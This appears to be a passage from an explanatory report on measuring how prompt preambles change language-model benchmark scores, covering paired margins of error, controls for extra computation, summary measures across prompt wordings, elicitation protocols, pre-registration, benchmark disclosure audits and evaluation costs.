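To find the margin of error, the evaluator records each model's change on each question as +1 if the model got it right only with the advice, −1 if it got it right only with filler, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then subtracts model B's change from model A's, which gives one number per question.

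| A's change minus B's | Questions (invented) |
|---|---|
| +2 | 2 |
| +1 | 25 |
| 0 | 331 |
| −1 | 39 |
| −2 | 3 |

These 400 numbers average −0.04, which is the interaction of −4 points. Their standard deviation is 0.457, and dividing it by √400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The margin is therefore ±4.5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helps B more. If the evaluator had treated the two models' gains as independent, the margin would have been ±5.2 points. The actual margin is smaller because the models tended to improve on the same questions.

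If a prompt raises one model's score by 4 points more than another's, an experiment would need about 1,000 held-out questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many benchmarks are much smaller, so a claim that a prompt suits one model better than another usually needs either a large effect or several benchmarks.

With more models and preambles, a single statistical model is more convenient than many separate tests. A *generalized linear mixed model* could estimate all the effects together:

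log(p/(1 − p)) = model + preamble + interaction + question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the last term represents how easy the question is. NIST, the US standards institute, applied statistical models of this type to 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. It found that the statistical models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

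The left side of the formula changes which gains count as equal. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to 93%, because a model near 100% has less room to improve. Two models can therefore show an interaction in percentage points but not on the formula's scale, so the evaluator should state which scale a claim refers to.

### Advice that buys computation

Suppose model B writes 2,000 tokens per question with filler and 3,000 with the strategy text. Any improvement in its score could come from a better method or just from working longer. This problem is obvious with Anthropic's request to use tools more than 100 times, but a mild request to be thorough can also make a model work longer.

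A model can use more tokens with one preamble than with another even when both have the same token limit. If it uses 2,000 tokens with the first preamble and 3,000 with the second, a limit of 10,000 doesn't change that difference. With a limit of 2,000, the second preamble may lower the score because the model runs out of space before it answers. The evaluator should choose a limit that runs rarely reach and report how often runs with each preamble reached it.

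A better control gives the model the extra computation without the advice. The evaluator could keep the filler and raise the reasoning effort until the model writes about 3,000 tokens. If model B then scores 68%, up from 64%, roughly 4 of the 6 points probably came from the extra computation and 2 from the advice. In an agent test, the evaluator would also need to match the number of tool calls and attempts.

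Whether the extra computation is a flaw in the comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to show. If the question is whether to add a sentence to a prompt, the longer answers are part of the sentence's effect, and the evaluator only needs to report how much extra computation they use. To show that the advice leads the model to a better method, the evaluator has to compare answers with and without it at equal computation.

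### Reporting scores from several wordings

Another weakness of the experiment is that it tests only one wording of the advice. The evaluator could report scores for ten wordings, but most readers want one number. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed four ways to summarize such scores in a single number, intended for different users.

| Measure | Calculation | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Score with the best wording | Building one application with a carefully chosen prompt |
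| Average | Mean score over all wordings | Presenting a new model |
| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − average) | Applications in which people phrase their own instructions |
| Combined | Saturation × maximum | Choosing one model for many different functions |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On a task about rhyming words, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 over all wordings. Its saturation was 1 − (0.74 − 0.17), or 0.43, and its combined score was 0.43 × 0.74, or 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would rank below Falcon by maximum score but above it by combined score, at 0.57.

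Each measure can mislead. The maximum is partly luck unless the evaluator tests the best wording on new questions. The average depends on who wrote the wordings, and a set full of odd ones will lower every model's score. Saturation doesn't measure how well a model performs, so a model that is wrong under every wording gets a perfect 1.

Evaluators can also report the lowest score, which is useful for a product that has to work however people phrase their requests. Luck can make this score too low, just as it can make the highest score too high. In a test for dangerous abilities, the worst case is the *highest* score, so an evaluator who reports a "worst-case" result should say whether it is the highest or lowest score.

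Publishing the full list of scores is safest, because an average can hide differences between models. If one model scores 70% with every wording, and another scores 80% with eight wordings and 30% with two, both average 70%. A company that can test its prompt would prefer the second model, while a company whose customers write their own prompts would probably prefer the first. An average is also meaningful only across wordings that give the same advice. Averaging scores across the four preambles in the circuit experiment would mix results with and without the formulas, and the resulting number would not correspond to any real use.

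Evaluators can test many wordings without adding runs. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average for OpenAI's models by drawing a random paraphrase for each question instead of running every paraphrase on every question. The evaluator of the circuit test could likewise draw one of ten versions of the advice for each question and give both models the same version. The result would then apply to the advice in general rather than to a single wording.

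Evaluators may also not need to check the paraphrases by hand when ranking models. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed the faulty paraphrases, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.93 to 0.99. But the benchmark's own wording is a poor substitute for an average over paraphrases. The OpenAI models scored higher with the original instruction than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest model, davinci, the original added 21 points on average. Newer models' scores vary less with wording, so a few versions may be enough for them.

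### Elicitation protocols and registered plans

Government testers have started to write such controls into their procedures. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarizes a checklist for its own teams. Researchers must choose a suitable baseline, specify the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning process. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers elicitation itself, such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

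The institute wants to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, so its protocol favors a thorough search for a better prompt. Someone measuring the effect of one piece of advice needs the same baseline and separation of data, but should stop changing the prompt at a point fixed in advance.

*Pre-registration* means recording a study's plan, with a date, before collecting the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this practice from medicine and psychology. Its protocol has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan after the third phase and adds the final report after the sixth, with an explanation of every deviation from the plan. Evaluators can still add analyses after registering the plan, and readers can see which ones they added.

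Registration in the circuit experiment would have two steps, because an evaluator can't register a tuned prompt before tuning it. Before tuning, the evaluator would record how the questions are split, how many wordings to try and the rule for choosing one. Before using the held-out questions, the evaluator would add the frozen preambles, the number of runs, the token limit and the main comparison. Naming one main comparison matters because testing three contrasts on two models gives six chances of a false positive. Model B's result would remain significant even after a strict correction for six tests, which lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008.

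A dated plan doesn't prove that nobody ran the test beforehand. Carro and colleagues argue that outside feedback discourages researchers from running it early, since a reviewer may ask for changes that can't be made once the study is finished. Researchers can also keep the plan private or share it only with trusted reviewers, which helps when the prompts are sensitive.

### What benchmark papers leave out

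Few papers that introduce benchmarks follow even basic statistical practices. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate.

The review makes eight recommendations:

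1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Measure only that.
3. Choose representative questions.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for models having seen the questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors.
8. Justify the link between the score and the ability.

The second is the most relevant to preambles. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a structured output format that can be difficult in itself, and Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately or allowing retries. They also discuss GSM8K, whose creators gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic could obscure its reasoning. They recommend building such help into the benchmark, so that scores don't differ just because only some evaluators supplied a calculator.

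Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined reporting more closely in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still didn't know which score to cite.

In an audit published in May 2026, one person scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they disclosed five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The table shows the average scores.

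| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, questions and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores contradict their suggestion that the scaffold category pulls down the agent benchmarks' average, which would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without that category. The gap between static and agent benchmarks comes mainly from the other categories, especially cost, where the scoring seems inconsistent. The static benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although it also reported some training computation. If MBPP had received zero too, the static average would fall to 0.59, still well above the agent average.

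The audit is a pilot with one auditor and twelve papers, and a second auditor could reasonably change several scores. It covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the later reports and launch announcements where most readers see benchmark scores. It also doesn't show how many papers published their prompts, because the system prompt is only one item in the scaffold category. For example, AgentBench printed its prompts in an appendix but scored 0.5 in that category because it did not identify the exact software environment.

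The omissions would be easy to fix. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who found no false statements, wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two agent scaffolds save a record of each run automatically. The record stores the system prompt as a *hash*, a short code that changes if the text changes. Readers can compare hashes to check whether two evaluators used the same prompt, but they can't recover the prompt from its hash, so the evaluator should publish the text as well.

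### What the controls cost

The circuit experiment needs 2 × 4 × 400 × 5, or 16,000 answers, compared with 800 for testing each model once with one preamble. At an assumed price of 2 cents per answer, that is $320 instead of $16. Agent tests cost far more. The same design on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite would take 12,000 attempts and cost $15,600 at the $1.30 per task that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

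An evaluator with less money can drop the filler if they only need to know whether a prompt works, not why. Running three preambles twice each would reduce the cost of the agent test to $4,680. Extra runs can't reduce the variation that comes from which questions happen to be on the test, so extra questions are generally a better use of money until the evaluator has used every question in the benchmark. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

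When a company adds advice to a standard prompt, the most valuable control is to run the test without the advice too and publish both scores, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. This is also one of the easiest controls. The full factorial design makes sense for claims about why advice works or which model it suits.

Planning and record-keeping take staff time but can also save it. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said that pre-registration speeds up its evaluations. In safety tests, publishing a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability would help attackers, so the evaluator can instead give the details to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

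### What a published score should disclose

Complete disclosure doesn't make a test good, but it lets readers judge which claims the score supports. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which nobody outside can check. Combined with the controls above, this suggests a short list:

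- **Preamble:** the full text, including system prompts, examples and addenda, with the score under the standard prompt for comparison.
- **Prompt selection:** how many versions the evaluator tried, on which questions, and how the final one was chosen.
- **Model:** the exact version, the provider, the date of the test and the reasoning setting.
- **Scaffold:** its version, tools and stopping rules.
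- **Computation:** the limits on tokens, tool calls and attempts, and the average use and cost per question.
- **Questions and grading:** the benchmark version, the number of questions, the grader and any known defects or leaks.
- **Statistics:** the number of runs, how the evaluator combined them, and the margin of error.
- **Claim:** the users and conditions that the score is supposed to describe.
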